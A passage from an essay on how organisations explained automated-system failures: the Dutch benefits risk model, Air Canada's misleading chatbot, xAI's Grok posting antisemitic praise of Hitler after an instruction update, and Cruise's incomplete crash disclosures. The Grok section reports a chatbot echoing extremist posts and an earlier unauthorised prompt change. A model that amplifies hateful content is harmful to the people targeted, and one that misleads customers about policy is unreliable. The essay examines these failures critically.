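EDRi adds that parents had no right to information about the model's logic because a person made the final check. The later European ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores weakens that argument when the reviewer relies heavily on the score.

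But the model was only one cause of the scandal, and the 2020 inquiry did not examine risk profiles because they were outside its remit. The authority targeted the 232 parents as a group because of the agency they used. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a family could lose the entire allowance over a small error, such as not paying part of their own contribution. Officials also knowingly accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents. The authority had received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the same amount every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.

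To understand these decisions, a parent needed to know how the authority had selected her, what its staff thought was wrong with her paperwork, and which rule made her owe thousands of euros as a result. Telling her only that "the algorithm flagged you" would not have explained them.

Parliament received a poor explanation too. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had put the 232 families in serious financial difficulty. The next month, a member of parliament asked whether stopping the payments had caused parents unnecessarily serious harm. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary responsible, answered, "There is no evidence of that." He later told the inquiry that this answer was wrong and "idiotic".

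Months earlier, in March 2017, an official named Palmen had written a memo concluding that the authority had acted reprehensibly and recommending a settlement with the parents. Her managers discussed the memo but didn't mention it when they briefed Wiebes on the Ombudsman's report. That partly excuses him for not knowing what his own lawyers thought, but it doesn't excuse the answer, because he already had the Ombudsman's findings.

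The inquiry heard several defences: the courts had upheld the authority's practices for years, several ministries shared responsibility, and officials feared the legal and financial consequences of admitting a problem. The court rulings give some support to the claim that officials could reasonably think the "all or nothing" approach lawful, since the Council of State did not reject it until October 2019, but no ruling stopped officials from telling a mother which timesheet was missing.

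A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that government bodies had passed on unsubstantiated risk scores. If the authority decided that parents had probably acted with "malice or gross negligence", it refused them a personal repayment plan, so they had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. The authority often had not proved that the parents it called fraudsters had committed fraud, though the label may have sounded like the reason for their debt. The committee recommended a right to personal contact with the government and warned that the same thing could happen again.

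### Air Canada and its chatbot

Air Canada's first answer to Jake Moffatt was better than its last. Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother died. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*, the airline's website chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada employees later told Moffatt that this was not allowed.

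Business Law Today recounts that when Moffatt complained, the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to a page about bereavement travel, and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The explanation was true, easy to understand and specific to the case, and Moffatt did not need to know how the chatbot had produced the wrong words. But the airline's response did not include the refund, which Moffatt put at $880.

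Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this a "remarkable submission" and noted that the airline had not explained its position. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the passage. The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of what the argument implied, though many commentators have attributed it to Air Canada.

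The airline's argument would be bad even if a chatbot could have reasons and make promises. The chatbot would then be more like an employee, and companies generally have to answer for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. The argument also blamed something that can't refund a fare or change a policy, which left Moffatt with nobody to complain to.

Air Canada argued, more reasonably, that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website, and some customers would have followed the link to it. But according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal held that people can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The airline may have worried that paying one customer would encourage others to claim, but its website would have misled those customers too.

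### xAI's account of Grok's extremist posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI first announced that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but said little about the cause. The next day, Elon Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

On 12 July, xAI apologised and gave a fuller account. It blamed an update to software between X and the language model. The update was live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these had led Grok to echo extremist posts. It wrote that it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, and had since removed the old code.

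This was a good explanation of the mechanism because it was specific, came within days, and was based on experiments much like an investigator's replays.

But people also wanted to know who had approved the update. Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review. So either someone had reviewed the July update and approved it, or the promised check had not covered it. The public needed to know which, because reviewers would need better judgement if they had approved the update, while xAI would need a better procedure if the check had not covered it. The July statement described old code and its effects, but not whether anyone had reviewed the update.

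xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of what changed on 7 July, but it doesn't show that the model played no part. A different model might have received the same instructions and still refused to praise Hitler. To find out, xAI could have run the instructions on other models.

xAI had a fair reason not to name the engineer, who could have faced threats. It could still have said whether the change went through review, which team was responsible for that review, and which manager would answer questions about it.

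### Comparing the failures

| Case | Truth | Kind of answer | Timing | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | It told reporters that the car had stopped for good, and omitted the dragging from reports to NHTSA | It gave the purpose of pulling over, when people needed to know why the car had moved with someone underneath | It published its own account of the dragging after three weeks | Different employees at different meetings, some of whom did not know the facts |
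| Dutch tax authority | It treated mistakes as fraud, and the minister denied evidence of harm | It gave accusations and asked for documents, when parents wanted to know what was wrong | Many parents waited years | Staff who could not see why the model had flagged a parent |
| Air Canada | Its first admission was true | It offered an excuse, when the customer wanted a refund | It admitted the error before the case reached the tribunal | The airline, which then denied responsibility for the chatbot |
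| xAI | Its account of the cause was plausible and partly tested | It gave a technical cause, when people also asked who had approved the change | It gave a full account after four days | The company, without a named person |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Checking the facts more carefully would have improved Cruise's first statement, but it would not have helped Air Canada's customer, because the airline had the facts right and still refused to pay. If xAI had issued its statement sooner, the public would still not have learned who approved the update. If a Dutch official had promptly and honestly told a parent "your risk score was high," the parent would have been no better able to object.

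Cruise can fairly say that its communications staff did not know about the dragging when they wrote their first statement. That defence stopped applying at 6:45 a.m. at the latest, when the company's leaders discussed the dragging. They still didn't know why the car had moved, but they could have written: "We told you earlier that our car stopped after hitting the woman. It then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath. We do not yet know why."

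People interviewed by Quinn Emanuel said that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to show the media only a short clip so that they would not see the woman's injuries. This was a decent reason to withhold the full video, but Cruise could still have made that correction by describing the dragging without showing it.

Fear of bad publicity and lawsuits is a weaker defence. Cruise's head of communications advised against an update that might start another round of news stories. When the DMV asked for a full video on 10 October, staff delayed sending it, citing legal concerns. Koopman thinks Cruise's lack of candour arguably did more than the crash itself to shut down its taxi service. That may go too far, because the DMV also suspended the permits over how the car had behaved, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to address that behaviour, according to NHTSA. Still, the omission gave the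 DMV a second ground for the suspension and led to the criminal charge.

A tax authority can fairly keep some of its fraud indicators secret, but it can still tell a parent which document it needs, because naming the document doesn't reveal any of those indicators.

Operators also need to choose carefully who will explain an incident. Only one Cruise employee, the engineer who played the video, attended all four of its main meetings with officials on 3 October. The chief legal officer said he still did not know about the dragging when he left the DMV meeting. A paralegal drafted the reports to NHTSA with little oversight from lawyers. Cruise needed one person who knew all the facts, had the authority to disclose them and checked that every audience had understood.

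The 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was more truthful, because outsiders wrote the report and were open about its weaknesses, but it too failed to tell the platform's users what had happened to their own files.
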